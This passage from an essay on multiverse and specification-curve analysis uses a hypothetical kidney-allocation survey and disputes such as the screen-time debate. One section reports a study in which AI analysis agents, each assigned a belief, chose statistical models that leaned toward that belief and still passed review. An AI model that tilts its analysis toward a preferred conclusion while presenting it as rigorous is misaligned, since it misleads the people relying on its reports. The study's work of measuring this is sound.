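The order of attributes is hard to classify because Del Giudice and Gangestad expect equivalent options to be equally good and to give similar results, and different orders may meet only the first condition. Listing life-years first is no more correct than listing waiting first, but respondents might give more weight to whichever they read first. A large order effect would show that the answers are fragile, but it wouldn't be a reason to prefer either order. Randomizing the order is sensible because it stops either attribute from benefiting overall and still lets the designers compare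 the two groups.

Wording an outcome as a gain or a loss raises the same problem more strongly. "Gains 6 years with the transplant" and "loses 6 years without it" describe the same facts, but given Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a designer should expect them to get different answers. One doctor might defend the gain wording because the patient doesn't have the kidney yet, and another the loss wording because the patient will die sooner without it. Neither argument seems decisive. The designers could try a version with both sentences. If pilot respondents understood it better than either sentence alone, the choice would become Type N and the designers could drop the one-sided versions.

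Whether to offer the equal-treatment answer depends on whether the hospital could draw lots between A and B. If it is willing to, there is a good case that the forced choice is the worse design, because it leaves out an option that respondents may want. If the law or the hospital's rules forbid a lottery, offering the answer invites respondents to choose a policy the hospital can't adopt. The decision to include the answer is Type U only while nobody has settled whether the hospital could use a lottery.

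In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman expect Type U decisions to be common and note that separate analyses make more work for authors and readers. Four such decisions with two options each would require 16 separate sets of analyses. They also warn that researchers who haven't registered a plan may decide which options count as equivalent by checking which ones support their result.

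In their simulation, Del Giudice and Gangestad doubted one of their four measures of inflammation, so they tested it using its correlations with the other measures and with a related gene, ignoring its correlation with depression. The hospital could likewise judge a wording without looking at the weights it produces, based on whether people can explain the question in their own words and how often they change their answers when asked again. This safeguard matters more for value weights than for inflammation, because the designers have no true weights to check their judgment against.

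### One good design, registered in advance

The hospital could also skip the list and put all its effort into one design. It would interview pilot respondents about how they understood each question, rewrite whatever confused them, publish the final survey with a plan for analyzing it, and only then collect answers. Nosek and colleagues (2017) recommend this kind of preregistration because hindsight makes it easy to mistake an explanation found in the data for a prediction the data confirmed.

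This approach has several advantages. If 1,600 people all answer the same questions, the standard error of the average weight is 0.15/√1,600 = 0.00375, against 0.030 for each design when the same people are spread over 64 designs. The committee gets one number and one set of questions that it can read and defend in public. Preregistration is also more credible for a new survey than for much of social science, because the hospital hasn't collected the answers yet. Researchers who use public data sets can't prove that they hadn't looked at the results before they preregistered.

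As Steegen and colleagues object, registration still fixes an arbitrary choice without showing its effect. In the invented example, a weight of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.00375 is more than seven standard errors above the switching point of 4/7, so A's lead looks secure. But an equally well-tested survey that offered an equal-treatment answer might have given 0.55, which is below the switching point. The standard error covers only the choice of respondents, and different questions could move the average much further. More pilot interviews wouldn't necessarily help, because people may fully understand both surveys.

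A single design is still the better choice if one option is clearly best at every step. Other designs may not be worth running if the weights only break ties, as in Freedman and colleagues' kidney exchange, or if a randomized test on similar respondents has already ruled out a design effect large enough to change the ranking. A hospital surveying its 40 transplant doctors would have only five for each of eight designs, so it would do better to pick one design carefully and admit that the others are untested.

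In other cases, the hospital can register the whole list of designs, along with the type it assigns to each choice and why. Nobody can then reclassify an inconvenient design after seeing its weights, which removes the temptation that worries Rohrer and colleagues. But the person who writes the list can still guess which designs will be inconvenient.

### Two opposed curves from the same data

A dispute about teenagers and screens shows how much the list can matter. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published specification curves for the association between young people's well-being and their use of digital technology, using three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and the United Kingdom. In *Improving Transparency*, the version in her doctoral thesis, Orben describes three main decisions: which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use, and whether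 to control for things like household income. Because she allowed any combination of well-being questions, the British survey alone had 603,979,752 specifications, of which she ran 20,004.

The median coefficients for the three surveys were −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032. A coefficient of −0.035 means that when technology use is one standard deviation higher, well-being is on average 0.035 standard deviations lower. Orben and Przybylski concluded that the association was too small to justify changing policy.

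In 2022, Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two co-authors published their own specification curves for the same surveys. They reproduced the original results when they used the original choices. They then examined each activity separately instead of grouping television with all other screen time, and separated girls from boys. They also dropped control variables that might be results of technology use, and prevented one questionnaire with many subscales from dominating the set. After these changes, the median coefficients for girls and social media were between −0.11 and −0.24. In *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (2023), Haidt writes that Orben and Przybylski made six defensible choices that together shrank the association. Haidt is a party to the dispute, and his own curves also depend on such choices.

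Some of this was visible in the original results. In the British survey, the median was −0.056 for social media alone, −0.068 without control variables and −0.005 with them. It was about zero when caregivers reported on the adolescents' well-being and −0.046 when the adolescents reported on their own. A careful reader could have found all of this in the bottom panel of the curve, but not the result for girls, because the list had no separate analyses for girls and boys.

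Del Giudice and Gangestad criticize the same list for a different reason. It included more than 15,000 shortened measures of well-being. They estimate that a single question from one 25-question scale has a reliability of about 0.14 (the share of its variance that isn't noise), compared with about 0.80 for the full scale. Under the standard formula, a correlation measured with that one question would be √(0.14/0.80), or about 42%, of the correlation measured with the full scale. Orben included such measures because earlier researchers had combined questions just as freely, and she wanted to compare her results with theirs. That is a good reason for including them to show what other researchers could have reported, but a much weaker one if the aim is to estimate the association.

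This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Orben acknowledges that biases and prior experience influence which specifications researchers include. Part of the disagreement is also about whether to study girls' use of social media or all adolescents' use of all screens. Rohrer and colleagues cite the dispute as a case where many analyses failed to persuade people who disagreed about what to include.

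The kidney tool's designers could produce a misleadingly steady result in the same way. Suppose offering an equal-treatment answer lowers the life-years weight from 0.60 to 0.52 (invented figures). If the designers never list that answer, they can publish eight designs that all favor A, and readers will probably find the agreement reassuring.

### Thousands of analyses that passed review

An independent expert could check every design on a list and remove the unreasonable ones. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested how much such a review achieves when AI agents do the analysis. They chose four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, they gave agents the same data and told them to analyze it rigorously. The agents' instructions differed only in a short paragraph that assigned each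 agent one of two opposing beliefs.

Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. With 20 agents for each of two beliefs on each of four questions, there were 160 reports. On average, the reports leaned toward the assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views that had analyzed the same data.

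Most of these reports passed review. A second AI system found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 (86%). Each of 40 analyses also went to three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field, and a majority of the three passed 31 of them (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed, so "no major error" is a fairly loose standard. The AI reviewer passed the two sides at similar rates, so the gap between them didn't come from one side doing worse work.

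Miao and colleagues also reviewed the models that agents on the immigration question had tried along the way, this time including agents without an assigned belief. Of more than 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed quality checks and review. About 71% of these gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. The measure of immigration mattered most. Estimates tended to be negative when the model counted all immigrants living in a country and positive when it counted new arrivals. Both measures are reasonable, and a reviewer who sees one analysis at a time has no grounds for rejecting either.

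Checking that each specification is reasonable can remove mistakes, but it can't make the list balanced. An analyst who wants a negative result can pick twenty specifications that use the first measure, and all of them may pass. A kidney survey would have the same problem if its designs were all sound but all happened to leave out the equal-treatment answer.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they saw their results and decided what to try next, and again when they picked a model to report. This supports fixing the list of designs before collecting any answers, because much of the bias seems to depend on seeing results.

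Miao and colleagues propose judging published claims against the agents' specifications. Their m-value is roughly the share of acceptable analyses that give a result at least as extreme as the published one. By this measure, 13.5% of the human teams' analyses were among the most extreme 5%. But the m-value depends on which analyses the agents produce, so the question of who makes the list remains. Specifications from another company's model ranked the human results in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). This is encouraging, but two models could easily overlook the same options.

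For the kidney tool, agents could write hundreds of survey versions, but people would still have to answer them. One run of 100 specifications cost about $1.68, whereas testing a single survey version on 100 people would cost about $300 at the earlier rate of $3 each. There will therefore be more possible versions than anyone can afford to test, and whoever chooses which ones to run will have most of the influence.

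### Sharing control of the list

One remedy is to let many people propose options. Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues were concerned that an analyst can still add or omit analyses selectively. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) sets out their step-by-step procedure for building the list with a large group. They tried it on an international project about how reading one word affects the recognition of the next, and concluded that it is feasible and makes the list more objective. The paper has more than sixty co-authors, so no single person's preferences can easily dominate.

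However, consulting more people doesn't guarantee a wider range of designs. Sixty survey researchers would probably think of randomizing the order of attributes, but they might not think of separating years on dialysis from years on the waiting list, which a dialysis patient might suggest at once. People with similar training can all miss the same design choice, and their agreement would make the omission harder to challenge.

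For value weights, it therefore seems better to choose contributors for their differences. The hospital could ask long-waiting patients, older patients, transplant surgeons, its ethics committee and other groups with a stake in the result to nominate two designs each. If Orben and Twenge had drawn up a list together in 2019, it would presumably have included separate analyses for girls, and they could have argued about what the results meant instead of publishing rival curves. Miao and colleagues used agents with opposing beliefs for a similar purpose, because an analyst without strong views may never try some options that a partisan would.

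Nominations can be self-serving. A group of long-waiting patients may discover that splitting waiting time into two attributes raises the total weight on waiting time, and an opposing group may propose splitting life-years. A limit on nominations keeps either group from filling the list with near-copies of its favorite design. Someone who hasn't seen any results should also check each nomination for faults such as leading questions. If more designs pass than the hospital can afford, it can choose the final set by lot, drawing the same number from each group. Four groups with two designs each would need 800 respondents at 100 per design, or about $2,400 before recruitment fees.

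Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement for value weights, and it would leave out groups that are poorly organized or that the hospital doesn't think of. The hospital would still have some control because it would choose who nominates designs, although outsiders can see that choice more easily than a choice between two wordings.

Whatever the procedure, the hospital should publish the full wording of each design it rejected and the reason for rejecting it. Del Giudice and Gangestad ask researchers to justify every classification with evidence or theory. They answer the charge that this invites cherry-picking by noting that readers can then examine the reasons. The reason "The question suggests its own answer" would apply whichever patient the design favored. "Respondents found it confusing" is acceptable if the pilot interviews support it and the hospital held the other designs to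 the same standard. A patients' group that thinks a design was unfairly excluded could run it with 100 people for about $300 and publish the resulting weight.

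## Whether different designs measure the same values

Two surveys can be fair, clear and carefully tested and still measure different things. Suppose the hospital gets a life-years weight of 0.60 from one survey and 0.54 from another (invented figures). The gap is a reason to be unsure of the weight only if both surveys measure the same quantity; otherwise, both figures may be exactly right. The case for reporting many designs has five premises, and the hardest to check may be that the designs all bear on the same question.

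### One question or several

Statisticians call the exact quantity that an analyst wants to estimate the estimand. *Visualizing vastness*, an article on ways to graph multiverse results, treats identifying the estimand as the first step of every multiverse analysis, and gives the effect of gender on wages as an example. That phrase could mean the whole gap between men's and women's pay, or only the gap between men and women in the same occupation. If an analyst includes occupation in some models but not others, the results will differ partly because the models estimate different quantities.

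A recent dispute in political science concerned this problem. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, examined what explains the generosity of welfare states, among other topics. They took 18 explanatory variables, formed all 262,143 possible sets of them, and combined each set with seven groups of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity and twelve technical settings. This produced 396,360,216 regressions. Most of the variables were significant in only 20 to 40% of their estimates, and nearly all had many positive and many negative estimates.

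Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist, objected in a letter to the same journal. According to Rohrer and colleagues, she chose one clear estimand and found that many of the models were no longer justified, and that those models had produced much of the variation. Uncertainty about which question to answer had made the results look more uncertain than they were. LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025) describes the result as a severe overestimate of uncertainty in the social sciences.

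In *Reply to Auspurg* (2025), Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that researchers disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the set risks assuming away what the exercise should reveal. They added that over 65% of the coefficients were insignificant even in Auspurg's restricted set, which concerned labor unions and social spending. This is weak evidence that the estimates disagree, because imprecise estimates of one small effect can all be insignificant and still agree with each other. Ganslmeier and Vlandas also found that results changed far more when they switched the outcome measure or the sample than when they switched control variables. This arguably helps Auspurg, because a new outcome or sample is likely to change the question. For example, the effect of unions in one type of welfare state before 2000 is a different quantity from their effect in all 33 countries since 1980.

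Rohrer and colleagues note that the same criticism had been made earlier of projects in which many teams analyze the same data. In one, 29 teams studied whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Some teams compared players' red card totals, while others looked for bias by comparing players who were alike in position, build and so on. The teams' odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.45, although two teams with ratios near 2.9 account for most of that. Among ten teams that had clearly studied bias, the standard deviation was 0.10. In a reanalysis of the same records that used 486 reasonable models, all of them testing for bias, it was 0.06.

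Analysts can still disagree when the question is stated. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed one stated claim from each of 100 published studies, and only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. A claim in ordinary words can leave the estimand open, which may explain some of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

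Before anyone drafts a survey, the hospital could write down its estimand, which is the average number of years of waiting that adults in its region think one year of life is worth, for patients like those on its list. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) had 146 teams do one task three times to separate the effects of interpreting the question, designing the research and cleaning the data. The hospital could use a similar method to test how much writing down the estimand helps. Several teams would design a kidney survey from a general brief, then design another with the estimand written out. If their weights spread over 0.08 the first time and 0.03 the second (invented figures), most of the original spread came from teams asking different questions.

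It may be unrealistic to expect every design to have exactly the same estimand. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) treats each check as a deliberately biased version of the main regression and proposes a "robustness radius", which measures how far the checks' estimands are from the main one. A hospital that adapted this idea would no longer have to assume that all its designs measure the same thing. But it would have to choose a main design, and a multiverse is attractive largely because it doesn't require that choice.

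### Which patients the survey shows

Surveys with identical wording can still have different estimands if they show different patients. The clearest work on this concerns conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles whose attributes the researchers draw at random. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, defined the quantity that most such studies report, the average marginal component effect. It is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute moves from level t₀ to level t₁, averaged over everything else about the two profiles:

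average effect = Σ p(r) × [P(chosen | t₁, r) − P(chosen | t₀, r)]

Here r is one combination of the other attributes across both profiles in the pair, and p(r) is how often that combination occurs. Because the estimand's definition includes p(r), changing p(r) changes the estimand.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) say in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that researchers seldom think about p(r). In 88% of the political science articles they reviewed, every level of every attribute was equally likely, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for the distribution. They reanalyzed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of imaginary candidates. In the original analysis, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chances by only 0.09 percentage points. But equal probabilities had produced many candidates unlike any real politician.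 When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to match the actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. For presidential candidates the weighting made little difference, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes.

Something similar could happen in a survey about kidney allocation. Suppose respondents think a year of waiting matters more for patients on dialysis. Each year of waiting adds 0.06 to the score of a patient on dialysis and 0.02 to that of a patient who doesn't need it yet, while a year of life adds 0.03 for either. If the survey's model leaves out dialysis, it gives an average weight for waiting that depends on which patients were shown. The figures in the table are all invented, and the respondents' values are the same in every row.

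| Share of patients shown who are on dialysis | Average value of a year of waiting | Years of waiting that a year of life is worth | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 1.50 | A |
| Half | 0.040 | 0.75 | A |
| Four fifths | 0.052 | 0.58 | B |
| All | 0.060 | 0.50 | B |

Converting the weights to exchange rates doesn't help, because the exchange rate differs between patients. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend drawing profiles from the population of interest or, less precisely, reweighting the answers. The hospital could draw its imaginary patients from its own waiting list. Better still, it could estimate separate rates for patients on and off dialysis. If A and B are both on dialysis, these respondents want B to have the kidney, whatever the average over other patients is.

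### Discovered, constructed or different

Even with the same patients in every survey, respondents may not have a value to measure. In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but don't always know what they are. In his view, people's choices in an unfamiliar situation may be impulsive at first, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, they find out what they want and choose consistently.

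Plott knew the contrary evidence well. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had reported that many people prefer a bet with a good chance of a small prize to one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. Plott and David Grether later ran their own experiments to test whether these reversals would disappear under careful conditions with real money, and found that they persisted.

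Slovic drew a different conclusion from results like these. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he argued that people often form a preference while they answer, partly from the question itself. In their 2006 book of the same name, he and Lichtenstein thought this most likely when the options are unfamiliar, when people's values conflict, and when they have to turn feelings into numbers. A member of the public deciding how many years of waiting a year of life is worth faces all three difficulties. Slovic didn't claim that people form every preference this way. Someone can be sure, for example, that more years of life are better and still have no settled view about how much better.

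A simpler possibility is that people have firm values, report them accurately and give different answers because the questions differ. Someone could, without contradiction, want an allocation system to save as many years of life as possible and want a doctor facing two particular patients to treat whoever is first in the queue.

A specification curve would mean something different in each case. Suppose, as before, that surveys describing gains give an exchange rate of 0.60 and surveys describing losses give 0.75. A and B tie at a rate of about 0.67.

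| View | What 0.60 and 0.75 are (invented) | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered preferences | Two distorted measurements of one rate | A, barely, if the distortions are equal and opposite, since the midpoint is 0.675 |
| Constructed preferences | Two rates that people formed while answering | Respondents' values don't settle it |
| Different questions | Correct answers to two questions | B on one question, A on the other |

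If people already have preferences before they are asked, the middle of the curve can be a good estimate, but only when the designs' biases roughly cancel. For example, people adjust their weights too little to ranges, so a set of designs that all used wide ranges would bias the middle. If people construct their preferences as they answer, the middle has no special status, and the width of the curve shows how unsettled their views are. If the designs ask different questions, the hospital should draw two curves.

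Practice could help tell these views apart. On Plott's account, the gap of 0.15 should shrink as people judge more patients and reflect on their choices. On Slovic's, each group's answers may become steadier while the gap stays, because people remember what they said and stick to it. The gap would also survive practice if the two versions were different questions, so the hospital would then show respondents their answers to both. Someone who calls the difference a mistake was probably trying to answer one question, while someone who can defend it was answering two. Both tests can mislead, because people may revise an answer just to look consistent, and a clever respondent can defend almost any difference.

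Surveys about kidneys lack most of what Plott thought people need to discover their preferences. A respondent who picks patient A never learns what happened to patient B and faces no consequences for a bad choice. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 4 of 20 people changed their opinions during the conversation and 6 expressed uncertainty about their judgments. The researchers saw the changes as learning, but the changes fit Slovic's account equally well, since people who are still forming their opinions also change them.

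### Splits, ties and losses

The blogger tpmorris, in *Many analyses*, gives three conditions for a sensitivity analysis to be relevant. It has to target the same estimand as the main analysis, it has to be capable of giving a different answer, and an analyst who got two different answers should be unsure which to bet on. The first condition is hard to apply to some of the kidney tool's choices.

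Splitting waiting time into years on dialysis and years on the list before dialysis changes nothing about any patient. If respondents then give waiting more total weight, the increase may not be purely an error, because the split can also let people express something new. Among the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, some valued waiting as a sign of urgent need, some because it meant years of dialysis and suffering, and some because they thought it fair to serve first whoever had waited longest. Only after the split can someone who cares only about dialysis give the earlier years a weight of zero.

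This explains why the two parts might get different weights, but not why their total would be higher when their ranges add up to the original range. The hospital could check by splitting waiting time along a meaningless line, such as years waited before and after the hospital last changed its computer system. If the total rises as much as it does with the dialysis split, the extra weight comes from the number of attributes on the screen. Both versions of the survey are meant to measure the same quantity, the total weight on waiting, so they belong on one curve, and the gap between them is measurement error. Hardly anyone would think waiting should count for more because it takes up two lines, even if, as Slovic might add, no total is the true one.

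Allowing a tie changes the answers respondents can give, but not the patients. Flanigan and Si distinguish two reasons for not choosing. People are indifferent when nothing important favors either option, and in conflict when strong considerations favor both. A person would be indifferent if a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but in conflict if it will hit either a thousand people or the person's own mother. Neither a forced choice nor a single "tie" button shows which reason applies.

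Philosophers have a way to separate the two. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), pointed out that if two options are exactly equal, a small improvement to one should make it the better one. If it doesn't, the options were never equal, and Raz called them incommensurable. The hospital could follow up every tie between A and B by giving A one more month of life. In the additive model of the original example, that adds 0.0025 to A's score, which is enough to break an exact tie. A respondent who still can't choose probably wasn't near the switching point of 4/7, and may not have a weight at all. (Some will ignore a month because it seems trivial, so the hospital should also try a year.)

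For indifferent respondents, surveys with and without a tie option estimate the same weight, and a tie locates it more precisely. For respondents in conflict, a survey without ties produces a number for a question they haven't settled. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolve such conflicts in ways that violate the fitted model's assumptions, for instance at random or by always following one favored priority. The resulting errors were large on some measures and modest on others. When the simulated people could report indecision, the learning procedure needed considerably fewer questions. The simulations don't show how many real respondents are in conflict. A survey could begin to measure this by offering "their claims are equal" and "I can't decide" as separate answers.

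Whether gain and loss wordings measure the same value is partly a moral question. People who judge acts only by their outcomes should treat "gains 6 years with the transplant" and "loses 6 years without it" alike, since the outcomes are identical. But according to many moral theories, taking something from a person is worse than failing to give it. Someone who accepts such a theory could see the two wordings as different cases and answer them differently without making a mistake.

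In *Philosophical Intuitions and Psychological Theory* (1998), Tamara Horowitz suggested that some intuitions that seem to support a moral difference between harming and not helping may come from the ordinary tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Frances Kamm replied that the distinction between harming and not helping isn't the same as the distinction between losses and gains. For example, a doctor who has no time to treat a patient may leave the patient to suffer a loss without having harmed anyone.

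Kamm's point applies to patient B. If the kidney goes to A, B's illness shortens B's life, but the hospital has taken nothing that B had. Under either wording, it has failed to help B. So even a respondent who thinks harming is worse than not helping has no reason to answer the two versions differently, and the versions share an estimand. The hospital still can't tell which version distorts people's answers, so reporting them separately still makes sense.

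The case is different if B already has some claim to the kidney. The hospital might have promised it to B and now be considering withdrawing it, or a new scoring rule might move down long-waiting patients who had nearly reached the top of the list. B would then lose something in a sense that matters to these theories. A survey describing either case measures something different, so its weights belong on a separate curve.

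### Whether people reason with weights at all

All the designs so far rely on the assumption that a weighted sum can represent what respondents think. The interviews give reasons to doubt this. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and to talk through three choices between patients. Some participants ignored differences they considered small, and some suggested that attributes they thought unfair should have little or no weight or should only break ties. No positive weight reproduces a pure tie-breaker in every case, because a large enough difference on that attribute would outweigh a small difference on another.

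Ignoring small differences is more damaging. Suppose a respondent compares life-years first but, if the difference is under three years, ignores it and chooses whoever has waited longer.

| Patient (invented) | Years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 6 |
| F | 12 | 4 |
| G | 14 | 2 |

This respondent chooses E over F and F over G, because the life-years in each pair are close and the respondent then picks the patient who has waited longer. But G would gain four more years than E, so the respondent chooses G over E. No weights in an additive model can reproduce all three choices, because E would have to score above F, F above G, and G above E.

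An analyst can fit weights to this person's answers anyway, but the result depends on the pairs in the survey. The respondent appears to care only about waiting if every pair differs by less than three years of life, and only about life-years if every pair differs by more. Suppose the hospital runs all eight designs from the small multiverse, but uses pairs that are far apart on life-years in every one. The designs agree, but the tool gives the kidney to F ahead of E, which is the opposite of what the respondent wants.

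Paired choices can't express some views. For example, someone may want older patients to receive kidneys in proportion to their share of the waiting list. Which of two patients should get the next kidney then depends on who got the previous ones, and a question about only those two patients omits that information. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable. They show that comparisons of single cases can't detect the most strongly inseparable priorities, even when the researcher knows that they might exist. They also show that Bradley–Terry and similar models correspond to a restricted version of their model, in which every priority applies to one case at a time and indecision is only noise. Changing the wording or the reference point doesn't remove that restriction, but asking about the results of a whole system, as Zilberstein and colleagues did, might remove it.

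The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". As *A strategy to what end?* interprets him, the models in a cluster should treat the same problem, and their agreement gives confidence that the result doesn't come from an unrealistic assumption in one or more of them. Agreement can't give that confidence if all the models share the same unrealistic assumption. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) explain in *Robustness analysis* that philosophers still dispute how much evidence agreement provides, even in good cases.

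Twenty interviews can show that people use rules other than additive weights, but not how often those rules change a decision, or how badly additive weights fit. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study had often changed their answers on two of the three pairs, and hard cases may encourage shortcuts. People's accounts of their own reasoning also aren't always accurate. A weighted sum could still be a decent approximation, as it was in Zilberstein and colleagues' heart survey.

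The hospital can test the assumption cheaply by asking everyone about E, F and G in pairs. Under a Bradley–Terry model, careless or uncertain answers will sometimes produce a cycle. The probability of choosing E over F, F over G and G over E is

p(E)p(F)p(G) / ([p(E) + p(F)] × [p(F) + p(G)] × [p(G) + p(E)])

if the three answers are independent. The reverse cycle (F over E, G over F, E over G) has exactly the same probability, because the same three scores appear on top and the same three sums below. This holds for any weights, and for any mixture of people with different weights. Noise should therefore produce the two cycles about equally often, whereas ignoring small differences in life-years produces the first one.

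Suppose 80 of 400 respondents give a cycle, 60 in the first direction and 20 in the other (invented figures). Chance would put about 40 in each direction, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so no set of weights would plausibly explain the result. An even split would be less conclusive, because respondents who ignore small differences in waiting time produce the reverse cycle and could cancel out the others. If the weighted sum fails this test, the hospital should also fit a rule with thresholds to the same answers. It can then compare which patient each rule puts first, but it can't plot both rules on one curve of exchange rates, because a person who reasons in cycles has no single exchange rate.

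## A worked specification curve and how to read it

If the weighted sum passes these tests, the hospital can put its designs on one specification curve. The example here has 16 designs for the life-years weight, and all its numbers are invented. All 16 designs show the same ranges, 0 to 20 for life-years and 0 to 10 for waiting, so the hospital can compare the weights directly without converting them to exchange rates. As before, patient A comes first when the weight is above the switching point of 4/7, or 0.571.

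The designs differ in four choices with two options each. The starting design gives a weight of 0.60, and each alternative option shifts it by a fixed amount.

| Choice | Starting option | Alternative | Change in life-years weight (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years | One line | Two lines, for years in good health and in poor health | +0.06 |
| Question | "Who should get the kidney?" | "Whom would you refuse?" | −0.03 |
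| Tie | Not allowed | Allowed | −0.02 |
| Time waited | Credit the patient has earned | Years the patient has lost | −0.05 |

Suppose every patient would spend three quarters of the years gained in good health. The two lines then have ranges of 0 to 15 and 0 to 5, and each patient scores the same on both as on life-years as a whole, so only the total weight on the two lines matters. Calling the time waited a loss makes waiting seem more serious, which lowers the weight on life-years. (Describing life-years as losses, as in earlier examples, would do the opposite.)

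The next table lists all 16 designs from the lowest weight to the highest. It is a specification curve turned on its side, with each estimate in the second column and the choices that produced it in the same row.

| | Life-years weight (invented) | Life-years | Question | Tie | Time waited | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | One line | Refuse | Yes | Lost | B |
| 2 | 0.52 | One line | Refuse | No | Lost | B |
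| 3 | 0.53 | One line | Give | Yes | Lost | B |
| 4 | 0.55 | One line | Give | No | Lost | B |
| 5 | 0.55 | One line | Refuse | Yes | Earned | B |
| 6 | 0.56 | Two lines | Refuse | Yes | Lost | B |
| 7 | 0.57 | One line | Refuse | No | Earned | B |
| 8 | 0.58 | One line | Give | Yes | Earned | A |
| 9 | 0.58 | Two lines | Refuse | No | Lost | A |
| 10 | 0.59 | Two lines | Give | Yes | Lost | A |
| 11 | 0.60 | One line | Give | No | Earned | A |
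| 12 | 0.61 | Two lines | Give | No | Lost | A |
| 13 | 0.61 | Two lines | Refuse | Yes | Earned | A |
| 14 | 0.63 | Two lines | Refuse | No | Earned | A |
| 15 | 0.64 | Two lines | Give | Yes | Earned | A |
| 16 | 0.66 | Two lines | Give | No | Earned | A |

The weights run from 0.50 to 0.66, and their mean and median are both 0.58. Nine designs put A first and seven put B first.

### Which choices move the weight

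We can measure each choice's contribution to the spread by how much it adds to the variance of the 16 weights. A choice that changes the weight by d puts half the designs d/2 above the average and half d/2 below, so it adds d²/4 to the variance. Splitting life-years adds 0.06²/4 = 0.0009. The four contributions add up to 0.00185, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.043.

| Choice | Contribution to variance (invented) | Share | A first, starting option | A first, alternative |
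|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years on one line or two | 0.000900 | 49% | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Give or refuse | 0.000225 | 12% | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Tie allowed | 0.000100 | 5% | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Time earned or lost | 0.000625 | 34% | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Splitting life-years matters most by either measure, but the hospital needs both measures to compare the other choices. Describing the time waited as lost accounts for nearly three times as much variance as asking whom to refuse, yet each moves the kidney from A to B in three of the eight pairs of otherwise identical designs. Shares of variance don't depend on the switching point, so a choice that moves the weight a long way but keeps it on the same side of that point can have a large share without changing any decision about A and B.

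The shares also depend on which choices the hospital listed. If nobody had thought of splitting life-years, the description of waiting would account for 66% of the variance, although its effect would still be 0.05. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) makes the same point about causal research. A breakdown of the spread describes only the mix of specifications the analyst included, and settling the remaining disagreements takes other evidence. For the kidney tool, that could be interviews about how people understood the two lines.

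The effects in this example add up, but real ones may not. Suppose that describing waiting as lost lowered the weight by 0.10 when life-years had one line and had no effect when they had two. An ordinary regression with one coefficient for each choice would give an effect of −0.05, which would be wrong for every design. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, criticize a popular way of summarizing multiverses for this reason. They instead use a tree, which divides the specifications by whichever choice best separates the estimates, then divides each group in the same way until further branches would explain little. In the hurricane data, a tree for 144 of the specifications isolated the only combination of choices that consistently gave negative estimates: a model of the logarithm of deaths, no adjustment for year, the logarithm of damage and a two-category measure of femininity.

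A tree for the kidney designs would split first by the number of lines for life-years, then split both branches by how waiting is described. Those two choices explain 82% of the variance, and adding the question's wording raises that to 95%. A designer who set the cutoff at 90% could leave out the tie option. But allowing a tie turns design 9 into design 6, and A loses the kidney. Linde and colleagues call the cutoff a value judgment and recommend registering it in advance or admitting that it was exploratory. For an allocation tool, it seems better to keep any branch that changes which patient comes first.

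If the hospital decides it can't tell whether "earned" and "lost" are equally good descriptions, this is a Type U choice, and the hospital should draw a separate curve of eight designs for each. With "earned", the average weight is 0.605 and A leads in six designs. With "lost", the average is 0.555 and A leads in three.

### Counting designs

The curve can be summarized as "nine of 16 designs favor A". A more detailed summary is that with two lines for life-years, A comes first unless the survey also asks whom to refuse, allows a tie and describes waiting as a loss. With one line, A comes first only if the survey asks who should get the kidney and describes waiting as earned credit. Linde and colleagues call the first kind of summary estimate-centric and the second specification-centric. They cite a review by Modrák in which about a quarter of multiverse analyses were estimate-centric, and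 they agree with the critics of that approach. The second summary is longer, but a reader who thinks one of the wordings is unfair can use it to work out what the result would be without it.

The count is also not a probability, so 9 out of 16 does not mean that A has a 56% chance of being the right choice. *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* (Hall, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls this mistake the "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent results are the most likely to be correct.

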